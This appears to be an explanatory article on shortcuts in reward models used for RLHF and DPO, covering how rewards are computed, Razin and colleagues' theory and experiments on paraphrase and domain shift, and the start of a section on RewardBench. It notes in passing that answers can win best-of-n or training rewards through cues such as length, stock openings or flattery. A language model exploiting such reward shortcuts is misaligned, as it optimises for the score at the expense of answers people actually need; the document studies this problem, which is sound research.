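# Token-level shortcuts in the reward models used for RLHF and best-of-n selection

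## How a reward model scores an answer, and what counts as a shortcut

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, meant to reflect how good the answer is. Developers of language models use reward models in place of human judges because training produces far more answers than people could rate. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a training algorithm adjusts a language model so that its answers earn higher rewards.

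Reward models learn from comparisons in which people or other language models pick the better of two answers, usually without giving a reason. If the winning answers also tend to be longer, open with the same few words, or contain bulleted lists, a reward model can match many of the picks by tracking those features alone. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. The reward is only a number, so researchers need separate tests to find out how much of it comes from a shortcut and how much from the substance of the answer.

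### Tokens and preference pairs

Language models handle text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for Google's Gemma. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) lists the contents of these vocabularies as words and word fragments in many languages, bits of computer code, emoji, variants of whitespace, and control tokens. The hyphen that starts a bullet point and the asterisks that make a phrase bold are also tokens. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

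A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". OpenAI's GPT-4 answered that Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update, but that political positions can change and it is good to check the latest sources. The person chose GPT-4's answer.

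Ramaphosa was the right name. But the chosen answer is also many times longer than the rejected one, and it has a stock opening and a polite caveat. A reward model could learn from this pair alone to reward correct names, long answers, or answers that begin with "As of my last update". Only other pairs, in which these features don't all occur in the same answer, can distinguish between these possibilities.

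### From comparisons to scores

To turn comparisons into scores, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score $r$ and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Suppose two answers receive rewards of 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$ is about 0.69, so the model implies a 69% chance that a judge prefers the first answer. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability. A reward of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing raw rewards from different reward models is not safe.

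Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.37 if the judge chose the answer with reward 1.2, and about 1.17 if the judge chose the other answer. In the second case, training on the pair pushes the two scores towards each other and then past each other. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The loss depends on the answers only through their scores, so it falls by the same amount whether the gap between GPT-4's answer and Flan-T5's comes from the name or from the caveat.

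Researchers usually grade a finished reward model by its accuracy on pairs it has not seen in training, meaning the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) count a tie as half in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two rewards, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5.

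### Three types of reward model

The Bradley–Terry loss needs a reward for each answer but leaves open how to compute it. An explicit reward model starts from an existing language model, the base model, and replaces the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. As the base model processes a prompt and an answer, it builds up a hidden representation $h_{x,y}$, a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in a model such as Mistral 7B). The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights $u$ that training adjusts together with the rest of the network:

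$$r(x, y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), explains that most implementations compute the score from the representation at the last token. By that point the network has processed the whole answer, so the representation can encode what the answer means, but also how long it is or how it began. The formula does not favour meaning over these other features.

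An implicit reward model has no such added layer. Its reward depends on how much more probable the trained language model $\pi$ makes the answer than a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, which is normally the same model before training:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become ten times more probable gets a reward of 0.23. Because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and the reward splits into one term for each token:

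$$r(x, y) = \beta \sum_k \ln \frac{\pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where $y_k$ is the $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ is everything before it. (This is where theorists look for the reason why implicit reward models depend more on exact wording.) Implicit reward models come from direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a method that puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss. The result is a language model that can write answers as well as score them, so developers who use DPO often never train a separate reward model.

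A generative reward model is a language model that receives a request, in words, to judge an answer. The simplest version, in *Generative Verifiers* (2024), appends the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", written $I$ below, and takes the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \pi(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

Others write a critique before giving a verdict, or compare two answers side by side. The request can also contain warnings. Lambert reprints a widely used one that tells the judge not to let answer length influence the evaluation. One has to test whether a judge model then manages to ignore length.

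"Discriminative" and "scalar" usually refer to explicit reward models, but the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also calls implicit ones discriminative.

### What the score is used for

In RLHF, the language model in training is called the policy. It writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights so that answers with better-than-average rewards become more probable. This repeats over many batches. Since the reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, often the policy as it was before RLHF began. The aim is then to maximise

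$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x, y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how different the two models' probabilities are. One can solve for the ideal policy exactly: it multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning that solution around, to express the reward in terms of the policy, gives the implicit reward above, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels out of comparisons.

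The exponential magnifies small errors in the reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.8 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^8$, or about 3,000, relative to the reference model. Under Bradley–Terry, the same lead means only that 69% of judges would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Actual training only approximates the ideal policy, but it pushes in the same direction.

Best-of-n selection is simpler than RLHF and does not change the policy's weights. The policy draws $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards matters, whereas RLHF also depends on their size. With a larger $n$, there are more candidates that can win because of a shortcut.

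### What makes a feature a shortcut

The term "shortcut" comes from research on neural networks in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data but fail when conditions change. Their example is a network that recognises cows by the grass they stand on, and so fails on a picture of a cow on a beach. They write that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", because grass and cow fit the training pictures about equally well and a person has to specify that the task is to recognise cows.

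In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) distinguish causal attributes of an answer, such as factuality and relevance, which determine its quality, from spurious ones, such as length and formatting, which only correlate with preferences in the data. They assume that the true reward depends only on the prompt and the causal attributes. They also assume that the link between causal attributes and reward would hold if someone collected the data again with different judges or different answer-writing models, while the spurious correlations might not. A shortcut, then, is a feature that predicts the preference labels in training but does not itself make an answer better.

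Two questions turn this definition into something one can test:

- **Invariance:** does the score change when the cue changes and the meaning does not?
- **Sensitivity:** does the score stay put when the meaning changes and the cue does not?

A yes to either is a warning sign. Both resemble tests in CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*. One of their invariance tests swaps place names in tweets about airlines, which should not affect whether a program classes the tweet as positive or negative. Another kind of test makes a change that should only move the rating in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to such a tweet should not make the program rate it more positive.

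In the South African example, one could test invariance by moving "as of my last update" from the start of GPT-4's answer to the end. The claims stay the same, so the reward should hardly change. To test sensitivity, one could replace "Cyril Ramaphosa" with "Jacob Zuma" and leave every other word alone. The answer is now wrong, but it keeps its opening, its caveat and nearly its exact length. Researchers call two versions of an answer a counterfactual pair if they differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature.

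Neither the invariance test nor the sensitivity test is enough alone. A reward model that gave every answer a reward of 0.5 would pass any invariance test. One that responded to both the right name and the stock opening could pass the sensitivity test, yet the opening could still decide which of two closely scored answers ranked higher. And if the reward doesn't drop when Zuma replaces Ramaphosa, the base model may not have learned who the president is. That is a fault in the reward model, but an invariance test is needed to show that the opening was driving the score.

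Reward scales differ between models, so a shift of 0.8 may be large in one model and small in another. To judge whether a shift is large enough to count, it can be compared with the typical gap between chosen and rejected answers under the same reward model. If the model fits the Bradley–Terry formula, the shift can also be converted into a probability. For two answers with equal scores, raising one score by 0.8 increases that answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 69%.

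### Which cues, and when they are legitimate

A token-level cue is a feature of which tokens appear in an answer, as distinct from what the answer means. The simplest cues are single words, followed by stock phrases such as "As of my last update". Headings, bullets and bold type also count because they are made of tokens, but they are harder to find by searching. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, treats length and counts of list items and formatting markers as structural features, because no list of words or short phrases can express them. Length fits the definition least well, since it depends on how many tokens there are and hardly at all on which. It is also the hardest cue to vary alone, because a longer answer usually has more content.

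A reward model that favours flattery has a semantic bias, which is a different problem from a token-level shortcut. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a paper on correcting such errors, lists sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, alongside length as a feature that can predict labels without tracking quality. But an answer can agree with a user's mistaken opinion in many different wordings, and whether it agrees depends on what the user said. The flattery therefore survives paraphrasing, and an invariance test that only changes wording will not detect the bias. The two problems can overlap. "Great question!" flatters the user and is also a stock phrase, so a higher reward for it could come from either.

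None of these cues is bad in itself. A numbered list helps someone who has to follow steps in order, and a longer answer may be longer because it covers what the user needed. Lambert argues against dismissing these cues as "just style", because how an answer presents information is closely tied to the information itself. He also notes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly, and that not every user likes them. This makes it hard to divide attributes neatly into causal and spurious ones. If judges do like lists, a reward model that favours lists has learned their preference correctly, but that doesn't settle whether the list improved the answer.

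Sometimes a single token is the whole answer. Christian and colleagues gave reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" "Love" is a reasonable reply, so a high reward for it is not evidence of a shortcut. Changing the word changes the meaning, so the question of invariance does not arise. If adding "love" to the end of instructions for filing a tax return raised their reward, that would be evidence of a shortcut.

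Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the prompt as well as the cue. Bullet points may deserve a higher reward in a recipe and a lower one in a letter of condolence. If a reward model adds the same bonus to both, it is rewarding the bullets themselves rather than any help they give the reader.

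## Theory: how the reward is computed affects its dependence on wording

An explicit and an implicit reward model can rank new answers differently even when they are built from the same base model and trained on the same preference pairs with the same loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, gave early results suggesting that the method works about as well on unfamiliar data as training against an explicit reward, but it left a fuller comparison to later work. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) reported in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well than an explicit one.

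Razin and colleagues argue that the difference arises because an implicit reward model depends more on which tokens an answer contains, while an explicit one depends mainly on how the base model represents the answer as a whole. Both use the same data, loss and base model, so only the formula for the reward could cause the difference.

### What one training step changes

Razin and colleagues analyze how one small training step on a preference pair, with prompt $x$, chosen answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, changes the reward of another answer $\bar{y}$ to another prompt $\bar{x}$. To get a readable formula, they assume that the hidden representations stay fixed and that training adjusts only the last layer.

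For an explicit model the calculation takes two lines. Let $g = \sigma(r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+))$, which is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights $u$ to

$$u + \eta g\,(h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-})$$

The reward of the other answer is $\langle u, h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}} \rangle$, so it changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) = \eta g\,\langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \rangle$$

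The reward goes up if the new answer's representation lines up better with the chosen answer's representation than with the rejected answer's. The formula doesn't include the tokens, so if the base model represents two differently worded answers in nearly the same way, a step that raises the reward of one will also raise the reward of the other.

Explicit models can still use shortcuts, because the representation can also encode an answer's length or its opening. The formula only prevents the reward from depending on tokens in ways that bypass the representation.

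An implicit model has such a bypass. Its reward comes from next-token probabilities, which the last layer computes using a matrix $U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. After a context with representation $h$, token $v$ gets the raw score $\langle U_v, h \rangle$, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities. A gradient step that makes a token more probable in that context adds a multiple of $h$ to that token's row and subtracts a multiple of $h$ from every other row, in proportion to the probability of that row's token.

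Adding up these effects over all positions gives the change in an implicit reward, ignoring terms of order $\eta^2$:

$$\Delta r(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) \approx \eta g \beta^2 \Big( \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^+)\, \langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}_{<k}}, h_{x,y^+_{<l}} \rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^-)\, \langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}_{<k}}, h_{x,y^-_{<l}} \rangle \Big)$$

Here $k$ runs over the positions in the new answer and $l$ over those in the training answer. The inner products compare contexts, much as the explicit formula compares whole answers. The coefficient $\rho$ is new. For a training answer $v$ (either $y^+$ or $y^-$) it is

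$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar{y}_k = v_l] - \pi(\bar{y}_k \mid x, v_{<l}) - \pi(v_l \mid \bar{x}, \bar{y}_{<k}) + \sum_w \pi(w \mid \bar{x}, \bar{y}_{<k})\, \pi(w \mid x, v_{<l})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. The next two terms subtract the probability of each token appearing in the other's place. The last term measures how much the two sets of next-token probabilities agree.

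For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.3 and "perhaps" 0.2 in both contexts, the last term is $0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38$. If the chosen training answer and the new answer both have "yes", $\rho = 1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.38 = 0.38$. If the new answer has "sure" instead, $\rho = 0 - 0.3 - 0.5 + 0.38 = -0.42$.

When the tokens match, $\rho$ is positive, so the implicit model behaves like an explicit one and similarity to the chosen answer raises the reward. But $\rho$ can be negative when the tokens differ, and similarity to the chosen answer then lowers the reward. This is most likely when each token would have been a probable choice in the other's place, as is usually true of two words that mean the same thing in context. So a step that rewards a chosen answer can reduce the reward of a good paraphrase, and a step that penalises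 a rejected answer can raise the reward of a bad one.

Generative reward models avoid this problem, at least in the simple version that uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Razin and colleagues derive a similar formula for them, but its token coefficients involve only the verdict tokens "Yes" and "No". Those two tokens are the same however the answer is phrased, so the answer's own tokens matter only through the representation.

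### Training "yes" over "no"

The contrast is sharpest when each answer is a single token. Suppose "yes" is the chosen answer and "no" is the rejected one. Both come straight after the prompt, so they share a context. Raising "yes" subtracts an amount from each competing row of $U$, and lowering "no" adds the same amount back. The combined update therefore increases the row for "yes", decreases the row for "no" equally, and leaves the other rows, such as those for "sure" and "nope", unchanged.

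Take a vocabulary of just these four tokens, each with a starting probability of 0.25, and suppose that training has raised the raw score of "yes" by 1 and lowered that of "no" by 1. The new probabilities are about 0.53 for "yes", 0.07 for "no" and 0.20 for each of the other two. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are:

| Answer | New probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.53 | 0.076 |
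| no | 0.07 | −0.124 |
| sure | 0.20 | −0.024 |
| nope | 0.20 | −0.024 |

"Sure" and "nope" have both become a little less probable, because "yes" takes a larger share of the total. Their probabilities have shrunk by the same factor, so their rewards are equal. This holds even if "sure" started out more probable than "nope", since the reward divides by the starting probability. Any number of training steps on "yes" and "no" will still leave this model unable to rank "sure" above "nope".

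An explicit reward model could apply what it learns from some words to others. Suppose the base model represents each answer with two numbers, the first of which happens to track agreement: $(1, 0.2)$ for "yes", $(-1, 0.2)$ for "no", $(0.9, -0.3)$ for "sure" and $(-0.8, -0.1)$ for "nope". The difference between the training answers, "yes" and "no", is $(2, 0)$. If the weights start at zero and the step size $\eta g$ is 0.05, one update changes them to $(0.1, 0)$. "Sure" then gets a reward of 0.09 and "nope" gets −0.08, although neither word occurred in training.

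The implicit model fails here because it scores a one-token answer using the representation of the prompt and a row of $U$, without using a representation of the answer. The rows for "sure" and "yes" are as separate as any other two, whatever the base model has learned about the words' meanings.

Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues makes the example general. It assumes that the representations are fixed, that every training answer is one token long, that both types of model are able to fit the training pairs perfectly, and that the learning rate is small enough. The test answers are also single tokens, none of which occurs as an answer in training. Under these conditions:

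- Both models reach perfect accuracy on the training pairs.
- The implicit model has an accuracy of exactly 0.5 on the test pairs at every point in training, because every pair is a tie and a tie counts as half.
- The explicit model, after enough training, ranks correctly at least those test pairs that a particular set of weights $u^*$ ranks correctly.

The max-margin separator $u^*$ is the smallest-norm weight vector that scores each chosen training answer at least 1 above its rejected partner. Earlier mathematical work showed that gradient descent on this type of loss converges to the direction of $u^*$. The guarantee for explicit models therefore depends on how the base model represents the answers. If the base model had placed "sure" close to "no", the explicit model would rank "sure" wrongly rather than produce a tie.

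The theorem applies to unseen answers, not unseen prompts. Razin and colleagues cite Im and Li (2025), who proved under similar conditions that implicit models can generalise well to new prompts if the answers stay the same. This fits the example, since changing the row for "yes" affects the reward for "yes" after every prompt with a similar representation.

These assumptions are far from realistic. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, nearly all of which will have appeared somewhere in training. Training also changes the representations, which adds terms to both formulas that depend on the network's architecture. The theorem shows that the mechanism can cause a complete failure, but experiments are needed to measure how much it matters in models people would use.

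### Agreement in other words

Razin and colleagues first tried a setting close to the theorem, but with short sentences as answers and with all of the network's weights free to change. They took 120 prompts from Persona, a dataset that asks language models whether they agree with various statements, and used 80 for training and 40 for testing. Chosen answers agreed with the statement and rejected answers disagreed. The wording came from a short fixed list:

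| | Agreement (chosen) | Disagreement (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "A truthful reply is yes" (or "sure"); "In my view, the answer is yes" (or "sure") | "Considering the statement, I say no" (or "never"); "My judgement: no" (or "never") |
| Paraphrase | "My response would be certainly" (or "absolutely") | "I lean toward not really" (or "nope") |

Explicit and implicit reward models were trained from four small base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each. On the original wording, both types had an accuracy of 1.00, including on new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 1.00, but the implicit models scored 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on the test prompts.

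The explicit models' perfect score came from structure already in the base models. Razin and colleagues computed the max-margin separator from the base models' representations of the training answers, before any reward training. It ranked 100% of the paraphrased pairs correctly in the instruction-tuned base models and about 97% in the others. Generative reward models also got every paraphrase right.

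The implicit models scored far below 0.5, the score that ties would have given, so they must have separated the paraphrases clearly but ranked them in the wrong direction. In the one-token example, the side effects on other words cancel because "yes" and "no" follow the same context. They no longer cancel here because "yes" follows "A truthful reply is" while "no" may follow "My judgement:". Raising "yes" in the first context lowers "Certainly", which is also a plausible completion, and lowering "no" in the second raises alternatives such as "nope". Negative values of $\rho$ can reverse a ranking in this way, though the formula alone doesn't guarantee it.

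The choice of phrases may have lowered the accuracy further. Both paraphrases of agreement begin with "My", as do half of the rejected training answers and none of the chosen ones. The first token of every answer follows the same context, the prompt, so the one-token analysis roughly applies and training directly lowers the probability of "My". The paraphrases of disagreement begin with "I", which no training answer begins with. This difference alone could take the accuracy below 0.5. It would still be a token-level shortcut, though a very crude one, and the accuracy of 0.02 would partly reflect the choice of phrases. The result held when Razin and colleagues changed the learning rate and $\beta$. Swapping the openings of the paraphrases would show how much of the reversal is due to "My".

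### Six base models, trained on chat and on mathematics

In larger experiments with ordinary preference data, Razin and colleagues trained reward models from six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, again with three seeds each. They trained one set on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of solutions to math problems. The explicit and implicit models fitted their training pairs equally well, with accuracy above 0.99.

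Razin and colleagues created a token-level shift by having GPT-4.1 rewrite 200 pairs from UltraFeedback's test set as paraphrases that share as little wording with the originals as possible, and as French and Spanish translations. They read 40 of the paraphrases and judged 39 valid. GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of all 400 paraphrases as potentially invalid. For domain shifts, they used RewardMATH and the mathematics and code sections of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The table gives the mean accuracy over the six base models.

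| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held out | 0.752 | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 | 0.667 |
| | UltraFeedback, French | 0.645 | 0.616 | 0.660 |
| | UltraFeedback, Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 | 0.672 |
| | RewardBench mathematics | 0.513 | 0.737 | 0.497 |
| | RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 | 0.565 |
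| | RewardBench code | 0.754 | 0.830 | 0.786 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held out | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| | RewardBench mathematics | 0.988 | 0.515 | 0.918 |
| | UltraFeedback, held out | 0.487 | 0.475 | 0.540 |
| | RewardBench code | 0.604 | 0.740 | 0.645 |

Among the models trained on chat, explicit models average 0.665 across the three reworded sets and implicit models average 0.602. In comparisons between models with the same base and seed, the explicit model scored higher in all 18 on the paraphrases, in 72% in French, and in 89% in Spanish.

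Explicit models are therefore better on reworded answers, but the evidence is mixed on whether rewording hurts them less. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both types by 6 to 7 points, so the explicit models' lead barely changed, from 10.6 points on the original answers to 10.8 on the paraphrases. As a share of accuracy above the 0.5 expected from guessing, the explicit models lost about a quarter and the implicit models nearly half, which supports the theory. The translations don't support it. By the same measure, French lowered the explicit models' accuracy by over 40% and the implicit models' by only about 20%, even though a translation changes more tokens than a paraphrase does. One possible reason is that length, numerals and list markers survive translation, so an implicit model that relied on them would lose little.

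Razin and colleagues argue that even the original test answers are a mild token-level shift, because they express familiar kinds of content in new words. This would explain why implicit models already trail on those answers. It also makes the chat results harder to use as a test, because they would then lack a baseline without a shift.

The comparison is cleaner for mathematics. Explicit and implicit models trained on RewardMATH both scored 0.97 on held-out pairs from it. On the mathematics section of RewardBench, which Razin and colleagues count as a token-level shift for these models, the explicit models scored 0.988 and the implicit ones 0.515, which is near chance. Implicit models did better on the same pairs when trained on chat, scoring 0.737. The ones trained on mathematics had presumably fitted something peculiar to the answers in RewardMATH. But RewardBench contains solutions to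 different problems, not rewrites of the same solutions, so the peculiarity could have been word choice, layout, or a habit of whichever models or people wrote the solutions.

The results under domain shift are the strongest evidence that explicit models aren't always better. After training on chat, implicit models averaged 0.720 across mathematics and code, against 0.621 for explicit ones. After training on mathematics, the overall averages were close (0.517 and 0.505), but implicit models won 89% of the comparisons on code. The theory gives no reason to expect explicit models to do well under domain shift, because a representation of a chat answer may have little in common with that of a computer program. It also doesn't explain why implicit models should do better, which Razin and colleagues leave as an open question.

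Explicit models also clearly lose accuracy when the wording changes, from 0.752 to 0.687 on the paraphrases. Some of the loss may not be a fault. When one model rewrites both answers in a pair, differences in clarity or tone can disappear, and the original judge may have cared about those. (Tests that follow the score of a single answer through a rewrite come under controlled rewrites below.)

Two other differences between the formulas might have caused the gap. An implicit reward uses representations from the middle of an answer, and it subtracts the log-probability under a reference model. Razin and colleagues trained two variants from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an explicit model that used the average of the representations at every token and an implicit model with no reference model. Each behaved much like the standard version of its type, so neither difference seems to be responsible.

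### Do implicit models struggle because they must learn to write?

A rival explanation is that implicit reward models lag behind explicit ones because they may have to learn to produce good answers in order to check them. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, a difference researchers call the generation–verification gap. An explicit reward model only has to check answers, but an implicit one is also a language model, and raising an answer's reward means raising the probability of writing it, relative to the reference model.

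Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can check answers without being able to write them. They call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct answer to a prompt at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. Theorem 1 says that an implicit model can meet this standard even if

$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le e^{\delta/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

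where each side refers to the total probability of all correct answers. The proof constructs such a model. It multiplies the reference probability of each correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaves the incorrect answers alone, and rescales everything so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling shifts all rewards for that prompt equally, so correct answers end up exactly $\delta$ above incorrect ones.

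With $\delta = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is about 3,000. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new model does so at most about three times in a billion. It would be useless for generating answers despite having perfect accuracy as a reward model.

Razin and colleagues tested whether training produces models like this by using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start along permitted connections. Finding such a route is believed to be hard in general, though checking a proposed one is easy. Each of the 1,000 training prompts described a network of ten points. The chosen answer was a valid route, and the rejected answer was an invalid ordering of the points. On 200 new networks, implicit models built on Pythia-1B, a small open language model, had an accuracy of 0.993,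 and explicit models had 0.980. The implicit models never produced a valid route when they had to write one, with one attempt for each training and test prompt.

This refutes the claim that an implicit model *must* learn to generate before it can verify. However, the task is easy for implicit models. Routes consist of the same ten labels in different orders, so a token-based reward doesn't have to generalize to synonyms. One can also check a route one connection at a time, which suits a reward that is a sum over tokens.

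A subtler version of the rival explanation is that the two types of model need different amounts of data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), by Swamy and colleagues, argues that when checking a response is simpler than writing one, an explicit reward model can learn the checking rule from fewer preference pairs than an implicit one. Theorem 1 doesn't address this, because it shows only that a suitable implicit model exists, not how many examples training needs to find it.

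The evidence in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* comes from models that summarise online posts. After ordinary DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs, a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones 49.7% of the time. The researchers then had that model write 25 new summaries for each post, ranked them with an explicit reward model trained on the same preference data, and ran DPO again on the best and worst, which raised the win rate to 59.3%. Running a second pass of DPO over the original pairs instead raised it to only 52.2%.

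If the explanation is right, the benefit should vanish on tasks where writing is no harder than checking. The researchers tested two such tasks. When summaries were only two words long, the extra round raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the reward counted the words a summary shared, in order, with a hidden reference summary, the extra round made no improvement (0.354 before and 0.352 after). Razin's account would also predict the second result, because that reward measures exact wording. The two-word result is harder to explain on his account, because summaries of different posts use different words, and an implicit model should do badly in that case.

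The win rates, however, are for text that a trained model writes, whereas Razin and colleagues measured how accurately a reward model ranks existing text. They accept that a generation–verification gap may help explain why DPO produces models that write worse text, but deny that it explains the difference in ranking accuracy. Both effects could be present in the same model.

Repeating the ranking comparison on ordinary writing tasks with larger and smaller gaps would help. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives a way to measure the gap without a formal notion of correctness. A model has a gap if it can look at several of its own answers and pick one that is better than its average attempt.

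Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, divide the problem differently, separating what would remain under perfect optimisation from what results from limited data. They construct a setting in which explicit models need fewer samples, though Razin and colleagues object that it relies on unusual forms of reward model. A 2025 workshop paper, *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, supports the view that writing is harder than judging and adds that DPO needs a larger model to fit the same preferences. It also attributes DPO's limitations to large vocabularies in which most tokens are rare. This is similar to Theorem 2, where a token that never occurs in an answer gets no update; a rare token would get only a few.

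### Consequences for DPO

A model trained with DPO is its own implicit reward model, so these findings apply to what it writes as well as to how it ranks answers. In the agreement experiment, when "My response would be certainly" gets a lower implicit reward than "I lean toward nope", training has shifted the odds between those two sentences towards disagreement, even though every chosen answer in training expressed agreement. The model would seldom write either sentence, because training made others much more likely. But it learned something closer to a preference for particular sentences than a preference for agreeing.

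In RLHF with an explicit reward model, by contrast, an answer phrased in a new way can earn a high reward directly. Razin and colleagues also found that explicit models leave a wider reward gap between the two answers in a pair than implicit ones do, relative to the overall spread of their rewards (1.01 against 0.81 on held-out chat). Earlier theoretical work had linked wider gaps to easier reinforcement learning. In a talk on the paper, Razin presents the results as helping to explain why reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model often does much better than DPO. That is an inference from ranking accuracy, because the experiments did not train language models with the two methods and compare them.

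Some researchers see the same design as an advantage of DPO. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) describes explicit reward models as suffering from distribution shift, while DPO's implicit reward "remains inherently aligned with the policy throughout optimization". As a policy changes, it may indeed write answers unlike any in an explicit reward model's training data. But an implicit reward changes with its policy by definition, so if the policy has learned to favour an opening phrase, the reward favours that phrase too.

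Scores on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, fit the general pattern. The implicit reward of a Llama model trained with DPO averaged 55.4, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit reward model built on a Llama model of the same size, averaged 64.7. The two were trained on different data, so this comparison doesn't show that the reward formula caused the nine-point gap.

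Several newer versions of DPO change how much each token counts. *TD-DPO* (2026), a method for dialogue about autism interventions, argues that ordinary DPO treats all tokens as equally important and can direct training towards irrelevant ones. It builds preference pairs that differ in only a few key tokens and gives the differing and shared tokens separate weights. *Se-DPO* (2026) learns the weights during training, but they are unstable. In one run, the fifth of tokens with the most weight early on overlapped by only 33.6% with the top fifth at the end.

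Better token weights should help when both answers share irrelevant tokens, or when the chosen answers happen to share an opening phrase. It is less clear that they would fix the failure on paraphrases. A weight on "yes" changes how strongly training raises "yes", but "certainly" still gets no credit of its own if it never appears in a chosen answer. Training on chosen answers in many different wordings addresses this more directly, as does a reward model that uses the representation of the whole answer. In such a reward model, the base model's representations determine which answers count as similar, and some of those similarities may have nothing to do with quality.

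## Benchmarks: what a high accuracy score can conceal

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers with agreed labels. But if the benchmark contains the same surface patterns as the training data, a reward model that relies on those patterns will score well.

### RewardBench

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) published *RewardBench*, the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Its 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, are divided into four sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

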